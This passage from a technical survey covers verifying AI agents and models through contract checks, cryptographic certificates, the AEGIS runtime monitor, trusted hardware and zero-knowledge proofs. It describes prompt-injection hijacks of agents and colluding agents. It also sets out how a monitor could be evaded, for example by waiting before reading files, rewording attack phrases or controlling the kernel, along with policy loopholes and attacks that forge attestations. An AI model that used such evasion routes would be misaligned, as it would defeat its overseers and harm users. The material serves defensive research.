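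A longer example shows how the contract restrains an untrusted agent. A family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract with a budget of 2,000 euros. The agent may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 and may send the passport only to the consulate. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no qualifying rating, so no proof exists and the Airlock refuses the booking. Later, the agent receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport elsewhere, and the Airlock refuses that too. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the conflict of interest or the malicious instructions, because both lead to actions that break the contract. The agency receives its 300-euro fee when the agent proves that the bookings are confirmed and the visa is granted.

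Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions always hold, whatever the agent requests, and formalize the work in Lean. The theorem assumes that the agent can act only through the Airlock. If the agent also knew the account password, for example, it could pay without the Airlock. The researchers have not yet measured how often agents find the required proofs in time or how much useful work they complete.

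### A certificate that hides the ledger

A bank may want evidence that an agent's payment is within the limit, while the agent's owner wants to keep earlier payments private. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes a certificate for such cases. It identifies the policy, the action, and the approved verification key and settings, and it includes any public data needed for the check and a short cryptographic proof. The proof shows that some hidden data exists for which the action satisfies the policy. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the bank learns nothing else about that data.

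To produce the proof, a compiler turns the policy into arithmetic, in which 0 stands for true and any positive number for false. "*a* equals *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)², which is 0 only when the two are equal. "And" becomes addition, since a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if every term is 0. "Or" becomes multiplication. For an old total *t*, a payment *a* and a new total *t*′, the spending rule becomes

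(*t*′ − *t* − *a*)² + *k* = 0,

where *k* is 0 if *t*′ ≤ 500 and 1 otherwise.

If the agent has already paid 350, a further payment of 150 makes the new total *t*′ = 500. Both terms are then 0, so the agent can produce a certificate. If the payment is 300 instead, the true total of 650 gives 0 + 1 = 1. Falsely entering 500 as the new total gives (500 − 650)² + 0 = 22,500. No value of *t*′ gives 0 for this payment, so the agent can't produce a valid certificate, and the bank refuses it.

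The agent might instead lie about the old total by setting *t* to 0. To prevent this, the public data must include a commitment to the current ledger, and the policy must require *t* to be that ledger's total. If the bank accepted a commitment to yesterday's ledger, the agent could spend the same allowance twice.

Gabbay has not yet published benchmarks for this scheme and lists the resources needed to produce proofs as an open question. The compiler must also be correct, because a valid certificate proves only the arithmetic claim that the compiler produced.

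### Monitoring an agent against its job

Checking every action in advance is practical when an agent works through a few well-defined tools, but an agent on a research supercomputer may open many files, start other programs and exchange data with other jobs. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, which is designed for such machines. AEGIS monitors what an agent does and intervenes when the agent breaks a rule.

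Each agent gets a profile based on its authorised job. The profile lists the files, network addresses and tools that the agent may use, and limits how much data it may send. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one. Small programs in the Linux kernel record when the agent opens files, reads or writes data, connects to the network or starts a program. Once a second, a collector on the machine signs this record and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut off its access to files, suspend the job, or end it and revoke the agent's credentials.

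The main threat is a hijacked agent. It has a legitimate user's credentials but follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads. Li and colleagues staged four such attacks on a real computing node, three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them:

| Where the attack comes from | What gave it away | Data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a shared data file | A forbidden file and an unapproved network address | 68 bytes |
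| Instructions left in temporary storage by another user's job | A connection that broke the network rules | 50 bytes |
| A compromised tool | Access to a sensitive file and an attempt to send data out | 519 bytes |
| Two agents working together | A forbidden file, and one agent reading what the other had just written | 503 bytes |

Detection took about half a second because the researchers launched each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval. With reports every 10 seconds, detection took 5 seconds. Little data escaped because the test attacks sent little, but a connection of one gigabit per second can carry about 60 megabytes in half a second. AEGIS therefore limits the damage from a violation but, unlike a check that runs before the action, doesn't prevent the violation.

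The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's capacity. Monitoring slowed programs that only opened or read files by 24 to 28%, which is a worst case for its overhead. AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 legitimate actions in six workflows. If those actions count as independent samples, the result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 7%, which would be far too high for a busy machine.

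In simulated tests of AEGIS, removing any one of four specialised checks let one attack through, and a profile that restricted only file paths caught no attacks. AEGIS caught the attack through a compromised tool only when it also searched for known phrases used in such attacks. That search is off by default, and an attacker can change the wording.

The evidence also depends on an honest kernel and collector, which Li and colleagues assume. An attacker who controlled the kernel could remove actions from the record before the collector signed it.

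### What the checks miss

**Free text.** A formal rule can restrict who receives a message much more easily than what the message means. For example, a contract may allow an agent to write to a customer, but there is no accepted formula for identifying a misleading letter. If an attacker persuades an agent to falsify figures in a report it is authorised to write, the agent might use only permitted files and tools, so AEGIS would not detect a violation. Otsuka and colleagues list verifying an agent's intent as one of five problems that current technology does not solve.

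For judgements, Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties choose an "expert", such as a particular model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as true. The hotel ratings in the travel contract work this way. The Airlock stores each rating, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one. The check is exact, but the ratings it uses are as fallible as a guardrail. A hotel could write its description to get a higher rating than it deserves, and the proof would then rely on that mistaken rating.

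Even when the Airlock checks every tool call, text can still leave through the agent's model. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, that company receives whatever the agent sends to the model. The parties must either let the company see this information or run the model in protected hardware.

**Harm spread over several actions.** A check that keeps a running total stops an agent from getting around a limit by splitting one payment into several, but only if the policy tracks the right total. Five agents with separate limits of 500 could each send 500 to the same fraudster with a valid certificate, for a total of 2,500. To prevent this, their certificates would have to refer to a shared ledger. Ciliberto and colleagues have so far worked out their system for one agent under one contract.

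A policy can also record facts about earlier actions. In another test by Wu and colleagues, an agent tried to move confidential data from a company's internal network to the internet. The policy allowed the agent to read the data and to connect to the internet, but reading the data marked the session as tainted, and another rule barred tainted sessions from the outside network. The agent gave up after 12 rounds. The policy worked because its designers had anticipated that the two actions would be dangerous together.

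Detecting cooperation between agents is harder because each agent may appear to behave normally. Software that analysed agents one at a time missed all four attacks in the AEGIS tests. AEGIS looks for one agent reading a file soon after another has written it, so agents could evade this rule by waiting longer before reading the file.

**Mistakes in the policy.** The safety argument for Wu and colleagues' payment rules depends on the total spent never falling, but the two rules they print don't require payments to be positive. Unless another part of the system rejected it, a payment of −300 would reduce the recorded total from 350 to 50 and make room for another 450, even though the solver applied the rules correctly.

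Other omissions are harder to find because they concern what people want rather than arithmetic. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but forgets to require matching dates. Every action could then have a valid proof even though the trip would be useless. They suggest using AI systems to search a draft contract for outcomes that satisfy its wording but the parties would reject. Wu and colleagues conclude that their approach is better at enforcing a few firm limits than broad business rules.

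**Mistakes about the world.** A proof about a payment concerns the ledger and the model of the payment tool, and either may differ from what the provider does. If the provider lets merchants exceed a card's limit by 10%, cards with limits totaling 500 could be charged 550 even though every proof was valid. The Airlock would have to reserve the extra 10%.

Some assumptions depend on people outside the contract. For example, a hotel may cancel a room after the booking service has sent a genuine confirmation. Authentication shows who sent the confirmation but not whether the hotel will honour it, so the agent could collect its fee for a cancelled trip. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that, before signing, the parties record who is responsible for each assumption that nobody can prove, what evidence supports it, and what will happen if it is false.

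## Trusted hardware or cryptographic proof as the basis of the signature

Most of the evidence described above is signed by trusted hardware. A verifier who doubts the hardware must also doubt the test score, the training record and the guardrail's report. For some of these claims, a zero-knowledge proof can replace the hardware signature. It needs no special hardware, but it takes far more computation, and researchers have so far applied it only to fairly small language models.

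### What a quote asks the verifier to trust

The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) sets out what users of AMD's confidential virtual machines have to trust. The list is short, and Intel's technology has a similar one:

- **The manufacturer.** AMD must have built the chip without a backdoor, kept its root keys secret, and issued certificates only for genuine chips.
- **The firmware.** The small processor that signs the reports must run code without exploitable flaws.
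- **Physical security.** Nobody may have tampered with the running machine. The design does not defend against this.
- **The measured program.** The hardware protects the environment in which a program runs, so a faulty test program still produces a faulty score.

For a large model, verifiers must also trust Nvidia, because its GPUs sign their own reports. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, very complex and difficult to inspect, which makes it hard for outsiders to look for flaws.

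AMD expected to find flaws in its firmware, so it made the signing key depend on the firmware version. In simplified form, version *v*, a number from 0 to 255, receives the chip's root secret after 255 − *v* rounds of hashing:

seed*ᵥ* = H^(255−*v*)(root)

Version 9's seed is the hash of version 10's seed. Nobody can reverse the hash, so an attacker who breaks version 9 can't sign as version 10, and verifiers can protect themselves by refusing quotes from old versions.

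The scheme depends on the root secret staying secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors using software alone. Anyone with the secret can forge a report for any firmware version, so a report from an updated chip of that generation no longer shows that the update protects the chip.

### Attacks on Intel, AMD and Nvidia systems

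Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 required physical access. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, while earlier estimates for such equipment were about $170,000. They used it to extract an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a valid quote for software that ran without any protection. They also got a language-model service running outside any TEE to pass Nvidia's attestation by presenting a different computer's GPU report as their own. On a recent AMD processor, they recovered a signing key from inside a confidential virtual machine.

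In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the underlying weakness in current processors with an update.

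In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed an attack that uses parts costing about $160. On Intel machines, it lets an attacker start a virtual machine with any software and get a signed report that carries the measurement of an approved program. The attacker needs brief physical access to the machine only once and can do the rest remotely. The paper suggests that a technician, someone in the supply chain or a government with legal powers could get that access.

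Hardware makers sometimes fix problems they consider out of scope. For example, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers updates against another physical attack as an extra precaution.

Chip makers can less easily dismiss software attacks, because a TEE is supposed to withstand an operator who controls all the other software on the machine. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, an attack that gives a malicious cloud host full access to the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and lets it forge their reports. It worked every time and needed no physical access. In September, *Mior* (2026), from the same research project, achieved the same result by a different method. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists released and planned fixes for a similar flaw in some of its newer processors. SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026) reports that Intel and Google found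 a flaw in Intel's TDX that could lead to full compromise.

Other attacks leak data without forging anything. *SKYFALL* lets privileged software recover data from AMD's confidential virtual machines. Researchers showed that a cloud host can infer sensitive data from Intel's confidential virtual machines by watching how a program uses shared parts of the processor. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) replies that programs inside the TEE can prevent this if their developers follow its guidance.

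A leak of this kind could expose secret weights, test questions or a patient's prompt, but it does not by itself change a test score. A leaked signing key is the exception, because whoever reads it can sign false outputs until someone revokes it. A Laminator enclave, for example, can keep such a key in memory to sign outputs faster.

A client can also lose data to an attacker even when the hardware works correctly. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the encrypted connection between a client and a TEE. An attacker can make the client verify a genuine server but encrypt its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the quote to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

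In the earlier example of a clinic that queries a hosted model, every reply comes with a quote that covers the question and the reply. The malicious server couldn't produce such a quote for a false reply, but it could read the patient's question, forward it to the genuine server and return the genuine reply. All four of the clinic's checks would then succeed.

### When the model's owner holds the machine

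Hardware makers designed confidential computing mainly for customers who rent machines in someone else's data centre. They assume that the data centre keeps intruders away from the hardware and that the main threat to the customer is malicious software on the host.

With a safety attestation, the party that wants to pass the check may own the machine. An AI developer with its own data centre can choose which server to tamper with, work on it for months and replace it if it breaks. Hardware makers exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, and those are the attacks this developer can most easily attempt. One successful attack could be enough, because an attestation key from a single Intel server can sign quotes for software on any computer, including computers the developer never modified.

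Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks that admit any computer with a valid quote, regardless of its location. After the disclosure, several of these networks began to check that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, or to accept only listed processors in places known to be secure. Such a list also makes a key stolen from an unlisted chip useless.

These remedies work when an AI developer rents its machines, because the developer could cheat only with the cloud company's help. They help much less when the developer and the cloud company are the same, as in the Google trial that Trask and colleagues described. A location check in that trial would have shown only that the processor was in one of Google's buildings. Someone who distrusts the owner would find the quote convincing only if an independent inspector controlled access to the machines.

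Old quotes can also become unreliable, because a training record may have to remain believable for years and the key that signed it may leak in that time. Anyone with the leaked key could then sign a false record with an old date. A public log helps, since a record that appeared there before the leak can't have been forged after it. But the log doesn't help if the owner secretly extracted the key before making the entry.

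### The gap between loading and running

Even sound hardware measures a program only when it loads. If a server hashes its weights when it loads them, and an attacker later exploits a bug in the serving program to overwrite some of them, the quotes it issues afterward still contain the original hash.

Hashing the weights again before every reply would narrow the gap, but at one gigabyte per second, the 15 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-8B would take 15 seconds each time. An attacker who controls the program could also make it report the old hash without reading the weights.

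The monitor EVOLVE, from the Waterloo thesis *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, collects evidence while the program runs. A preparation tool first rewrites the machine-learning program so that its memory accesses have to go through the monitor. So do its indirect calls, which are jumps to an address that the program works out as it runs. During the run, the monitor makes two checks:

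1. It checks whether the right part of the program is changing the output. If some other part writes to it, the evidence no longer supports the result.
2. It checks the destination of each indirect call. Otherwise an attacker could jump into the middle of the monitor's own code and alter its records.

The monitor then produces evidence that the expected code computed the output. Verifiers still have to trust the monitor, which is part of the measured software, but they no longer have to assume that the larger program around it has stayed intact since loading. The thesis tests EVOLVE only on an Intel processor. Most of a language model's computation runs on a GPU, where a monitor would have to track many more memory accesses.

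### How a zero-knowledge proof covers a model's output

A zero-knowledge proof lets people verify a claim about a computation mathematically, without trusting the computer's owner. *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) applies this idea to model testing. A zk-SNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without interacting with the prover. The method proves that a model produced particular outputs on a dataset, then combines the proofs into a certificate that a model with fixed, secret weights reached a stated accuracy or fairness score.

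If the test data are public beforehand, a developer can train on them. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prevent this by fixing the order of events:

1. The auditor chooses how to score the model and which scores are acceptable. The developer turns the model's architecture and the scoring rule into a public set of equations.
2. The developer commits to the weights. The commitment hides them, but the developer can't change them afterwards.
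3. Only then does the auditor choose the test sequences and send them over.
4. The developer runs the model and commits to the score and to the output of every layer.
5. The developer proves that the score follows from the weights and the test sequences, working backwards one layer at a time.

The equations use whole numbers modulo a large prime *p*, so the developer first rounds the weights to a fixed number of digits. A language model's computation is mostly multiplying weights by inputs and adding the products. A method called sumcheck lets the developer prove that such a sum is correct without the auditor having to recompute it.

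Suppose the secret weights are 1 and 2, the public inputs are 5 and 6, and the developer claims that 1 · 5 + 2 · 6 = 17. Draw a straight line through each pair:

*w*(*t*) = 1 + *t* and *x*(*t*) = 5 + *t*

At *t* = 0 the lines give the first weight and input, and at *t* = 1 they give the second. The developer multiplies the two lines and sends the result:

*g*(*t*) = *w*(*t*) · *x*(*t*) = *t*² + 6*t* + 5

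The auditor checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 5 + 12 = 17, then picks a random value, say *t* = 3. The formula gives *g*(3) = 32. The auditor works out *x*(3) = 8 from the inputs, and the developer uses the commitment to prove that *w*(3) = 4. Their product, 4 · 8 = 32, matches *g*(3).

A developer who claimed 18 would have to send a different formula, since *g*(0) + *g*(1) must equal the claim. Two different quadratic formulas agree for at most two values of *t*, so the false formula would pass a check at a random *t* with probability at most 2/*p*, which is negligible for a prime with more than 70 digits. A row of 4,096 weights takes twelve such rounds, because 4,096 = 2¹². In a complete system, random masks keep intermediate values such as *w*(3) from revealing anything about the weights.

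Some operations, such as exponentials, don't reduce to sums and products. For these, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. Softmax, which turns a model's internal scores into proportions, needs many of these table lookups and took 56 to 64% of the proving time in Liang and colleagues' benchmarks.

### What the proofs cost

A proof for one run of a language model takes minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a 2024 system called zkLLM on Llama-2-7B. Proving one inference took 388 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. Sun, Li and Zhang, who introduced the system in *zkLLM* (2024), proved complete inferences on 13-billion-parameter models in under 15 minutes. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured another system on an ordinary processor with 32 threads. With a 16-token input, a proof took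 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 model and 526 seconds for one of the larger ones. Increasing the input from 4 to 32 tokens made proofs take about 1.8 times as long.

The newest figures are lower. Liang and colleagues report 41 to 59 seconds for a sequence of 512 tokens on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds on a model with 13 billion. They timed the main operations separately on artificial data and added up the results, without proving a complete run of any model. The developer also has to commit to the weights once, which takes a little over two minutes per billion parameters.

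Proofs of training are far more expensive because they have to cover every update of the weights. The older systems that Liang and colleagues list for comparison handle only small models:

| What the system proves | System | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inference | zkLLM | Language model, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds |
| A score on 512 tokens | zkLLMPoT | Language model, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds (sum of separate timings) |
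| One training step | ZKAudit | Image classifier, 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds |
| One training step | Kaizen | Image classifier, 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| Training with differential privacy | Confidential-DPproof | Simple classifier, 41,000 parameters | 100 hours |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 training steps would take 102 days for a network with less than a tenth as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2. PAL\*M's signed record added at most 6% to the training time of that GPT-2 model. The systems ran on different hardware, so only large differences between their results are meaningful.

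Although its name stands for a proof of training, zkLLMPoT proves only how the finished model scores, so the computation it needs doesn't grow with the length of the training run. It can't show which data the developer used or whether they added noise for privacy.

One way to shorten the wait is to divide the proof by layer, as *NanoZK* (2026) does. The prover runs the model once and publishes a hash of the values that pass from each layer to the next. Separate machines then prove the layers at the same time. With enough machines, the wait is hardly longer than the time it takes to prove the slowest layer, but the total computation doesn't fall.

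The other way is to prove only a small part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a scheme that commits to all the values in a run of Llama-2-7B in about 6 milliseconds, and the client checks the proof in 12. The proof contains the values and weights along a path through the network, so the client sees those weights.

### Choosing between them

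| | Trusted hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The chip makers' keys and firmware, physical security, and the measured program | Cryptographic assumptions, the equations that represent the model, and the program that checks the proof |
| Cost | A few percent for well-configured inference on recent GPUs | Roughly one to fifteen minutes for a single run of a language model |
| Model size | Any model that fits on GPUs with a confidential mode | Language models with up to 13 billion parameters so far |
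| Secrecy | Can hide the weights from the auditor and the questions from the developer, unless data leaks | Hides the weights from the auditor, but the developer sees the questions |
| Properties | The result of any program, including tests, training runs and guardrails | Single runs and simple scores, and training only for small models |

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer gains nothing by tampering with their own machine, which is the strongest reason to accept the extra computation. The proof still depends on software, though. A false claim can pass if the equations leave out a step of the model or the program that checks the proof has a bug.

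If the test questions are valuable, the need to keep them secret is a reason to use trusted hardware. To produce a cryptographic proof, the developer has to run the model on the questions and therefore sees all of them. The auditor then needs new questions for the next model. A TEE can hide the questions from the developer, so the auditor can reuse them for many models.

The range of properties is also narrower than it appears. Liang and colleagues propose a safety check that measures the probability the model assigns to a set of refusals somebody else wrote. A clinic would rather know what the model writes when someone asks it for something harmful. To prove what it writes, the developer would also have to prove how the model selected each word of its reply.

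A developer could combine the two methods by proving a test score once and then serving the model from a TEE that signs each reply. Both must concern the same model, but the proof covers weights rounded to whole numbers, so the developer must either serve that rounded version or show that the score also holds for the model it serves.

Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs both show that a computation took place, but neither makes the result a better guide to safety. A test with no failures gives the same upper bound on the failure rate whether a chip signs the result or a proof establishes it. A hidden backdoor is equally hard to detect with either method. Liang and colleagues write that their certificate "should not be read as a broader guarantee about a model's safety".

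Proofs can take so long to generate that they limit the length of the test, which weakens the evidence. At 50 seconds per prompt, a single GPU would need almost five years to generate proofs for the three million prompts needed to show a failure rate below one in a million. An auditor with a fixed budget may therefore have to choose between stronger evidence that the test took place and a test long enough to detect rare failures.

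## What deployed systems attest and what rule-makers ask for

Several companies have designed or run AI services that attest their software to customers. They use attestation to support privacy promises, mainly that nobody else can read a user's prompts. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for personal devices, and the AI developer Cohere's *Remote Attestation* documents Model Vault Encrypted, a service for businesses. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design rather than a running service.

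| | What the hashes cover | Who checks them | Builds and public records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | All code on the server | The user's device | Public log of measurements, with software images within 90 days. Outsiders can't reproduce the builds |
| Google | Server software, from start-up to the application | The user's device for the first server, Google's own systems for the rest | Public ledger of application hashes |
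| Cohere | Firmware, kernel, inference program, container policy, and GPU firmware and driver | The customer's own software on AMD machines, Intel on Intel machines | Open source, reproducible builds and a public log of signed policies |
| Anthropic's design | A general program that loads and runs models | The model's owner and, if the source is open, the customer | Recommends source code that all parties can audit, and ways to match it to the binary, such as reproducible builds |

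None of the four includes a claim about how the model behaves. Apple's five core requirements, for example, concern what happens to user data, who can access the servers, and whether outsiders can verify those promises.

### What outsiders can learn about Apple's service

An Apple device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the public log. Apple has up to 90 days to publish the software itself, so a device may accept a release before outsiders can inspect it. Apple can't remove the log entry undetected, so a malicious release would leave a trace.

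Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers run the published software on a Mac. The tools use "demonstration models", so they are better suited to studying how the software handles data than how the production model answers. Apple offers up to $1 million for a remote attack on users' requests and $100,000 for a way to run unattested code. None of its published reward categories covers harmful or false answers.

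In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested the production model. Apple provides no interface for outside programs, so they switched off security protections on a Mac and sent questions through an internal interface. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored below Apple's published result when they used the prompting method from Apple's 2024 benchmark. They suggested possible reasons, including a different version of the test, different settings, or a served model that differs from the one Apple benchmarked. A signed score containing the hash of the served weights would have settled whether the models differed.

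Apple publishes only part of the source code. Dittmar and colleagues could not rebuild the programs from it, so they had to reverse-engineer the software on the device to learn whether it followed Apple's specification. They also found that the live service seemed to skip a signature check that appears in the published code.

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, report that Apple and Google built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, components that could leak user data must have their software attested through at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker who extracted one vendor's signing key would still need the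 other's. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

### Who does the checking elsewhere

In Google's service, the user's device verifies the first server it contacts. That server then connects to the machines that run the model. Google has checked those machines against its internal reference values, so users depend on Google for that part of the system. Google publishes the hashes of its application programs before the programs handle traffic, and plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

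Google also commissioned a review from NCC Group. The resulting *Public Report* (2025) records that ten consultants spent 100 person-days between April and September 2025 examining the architecture, the encryption, the ledger system and some source code. But Google updates its infrastructure frequently. A new hash in the ledger shows that a program has changed, but someone has to look at the change to find out whether the consultants' conclusions still hold.

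Cohere's customers can do more of the checking themselves. On AMD machines, a program on the customer's computer sends a nonce and appraises the evidence, relying on Nvidia only for the GPU. On Intel machines, Intel's attestation service issues a token that lasts a few minutes, and customers can ask Intel for evidence that the service ran unmodified code. Google now offers the same Intel service to users of its Confidential Space product (Lugani and Narjala, 2026, *Verifiable, private AI*), so they no longer need Google to act as verifier.

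Every reply from Cohere's service comes with an attestation certificate, but the list of measured components doesn't name the model's weights. In its *Security Model*, Cohere sets the goal that none of the companies involved can read prompts or replies.

In Anthropic's design, the measured program starts without a model. It fetches encrypted weights, proves its identity to a key server, and decrypts the weights in protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the same program can serve many models, so its hash doesn't identify which model is loaded. To identify the model, the program would also have to hash the decrypted weights and put the result in the quote, as PAL\*M does. The design does serve one safety purpose by making it harder to steal the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities.

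NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists problems that confidential computing doesn't prevent, including a malicious software image from the model's provider, flawed inference code, and an application that logs its users' prompts. Public source code and reproducible builds help outsiders find such problems.

Extending these services to safety tests would require few new parts. Apple's devices already reject a server whose software is missing from the log. If each entry also had to contain the hash of the weights and a signed test record, the devices could reject an untested model in the same way.

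### What the standards can express

Verifiers and provers also need a common format for their claims. The IETF published one, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), as RFC 9711 in 2025. A token is a signed list of claims, each with a label and a value. The standard labels cover the nonce, the hardware model, the software's name and version, whether debugging is off, and the measurements. One token can contain another, so a server's token can include its GPU's.

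Two of the standard claims in RFC 9711 come close to property attestation. One gives the result of comparing measurements with reference values, and the other points to letters of approval from a certification body, much like the property certificates proposed in 2004. The RFC defines no claim for a model's weights, a test set or a score. Anyone can define further claims, but "violation rate: 0.2%" is useful only if both sides know which test, marking program and standing instructions produced it. A token would need to include the hashes of all three as well as the number.

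Work on AI agents has focused on identity. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, report that the US standards institute NIST began a project in 2026 on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. They recommend SPIFFE, an existing standard that gives each running program a cryptographic identity. A bank can use this identity to tell which agent is requesting a payment and look up what that agent may do, but it still has to check the payment.

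The Open Source Security Foundation released a model-signing tool in 2025. It hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Anyone who downloads the model can then confirm that the files are the ones the signer released. Attestation can also show that a remote machine loaded the same files. If the folder includes a model card, the signature covers the card's safety claims too, but readers still have to trust the signer that those claims are true.

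### What laws and agreements would need

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them by standardised methods and document adversarial tests. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the technical file must include test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people. These signed reports are closer to attestation in the looser sense that RAND describes, because the signature identifies who vouches for the report. An amendment postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

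California's frontier AI law, SB 53, passed in 2025. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to state how much outside evaluators were involved.

Neither law requires attested hardware, but a developer could still attach an attestation quote to a test report. If the developer also served the model from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a regulator could check that customers were using the tested model.

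Agreements between states would rely more on technical evidence, because a government may not believe a rival's paperwork. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider a rule that states may deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating their risks. They identify six largely independent ways to check compliance with such rules. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They warn that many of the necessary technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

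A limit on training is harder to verify than a rule about testing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that firmware on AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. The developer would keep enough records to show an inspector which training run produced the snapshot. Inspectors would also track the supply of chips so nobody could collect a large number in secret.

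Tracking chips is essential because attestation produces evidence only about machines that take part. A signed training record can show that a declared run stayed below a limit such as 10²⁶ operations, but an undeclared data centre would produce no record. Inspectors need a count of the world's chips and an account of how each large group is being used.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers using trusted hardware for this kind of oversight, which is far faster than using zero-knowledge proofs. But a state that controls the inspected data centre could tamper with the machines, and its rival might distrust a chip whose maker answers to that state. Apple's rule about independent vendors suggests a partial remedy. If each side supplied one of two roots of trust, neither could forge a complete attestation alone.

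### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In late 2026, two leading laboratories gave outside evaluators inside access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

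People with this kind of access can investigate how a score came about. They can check the experiment records to see how many versions of a model the laboratory tried before it got a clean result, and ask the engineers whether they trained the model on questions similar to those in the test. They can also read transcripts for signs that the model recognised the test, or decide that the test omits the most worrying use. They can do all of this without anyone first writing a formal safety policy.

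The evaluators' judgements depend on what the company lets them examine and what they notice. Readers who weren't there have to trust the evaluators, and a redaction may remove the detail needed to check a conclusion.

A report also identifies a model by name, and a company can change the weights, standing instructions or guardrail without changing the name. Dittmar and colleagues faced this problem as outsiders when a new model was announced midway through their benchmarks, which ran from December 2025 to early March 2026. They repeated selected questions, got the same results, and concluded that the model had not changed. If every reply had carried a signed hash of the weights, they could have compared the hashes instead. A customer could make the same comparison long after the evaluators had finished.

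Evaluators could combine the two kinds of evidence by printing in their report the hashes of the weights they examined, the standing instructions and the guardrail. They should compute these hashes from the production files instead of accepting values from the company. The report would then serve as a property certificate, and customers could match it to each reply if the company served the model from a TEE that signs the same hashes.
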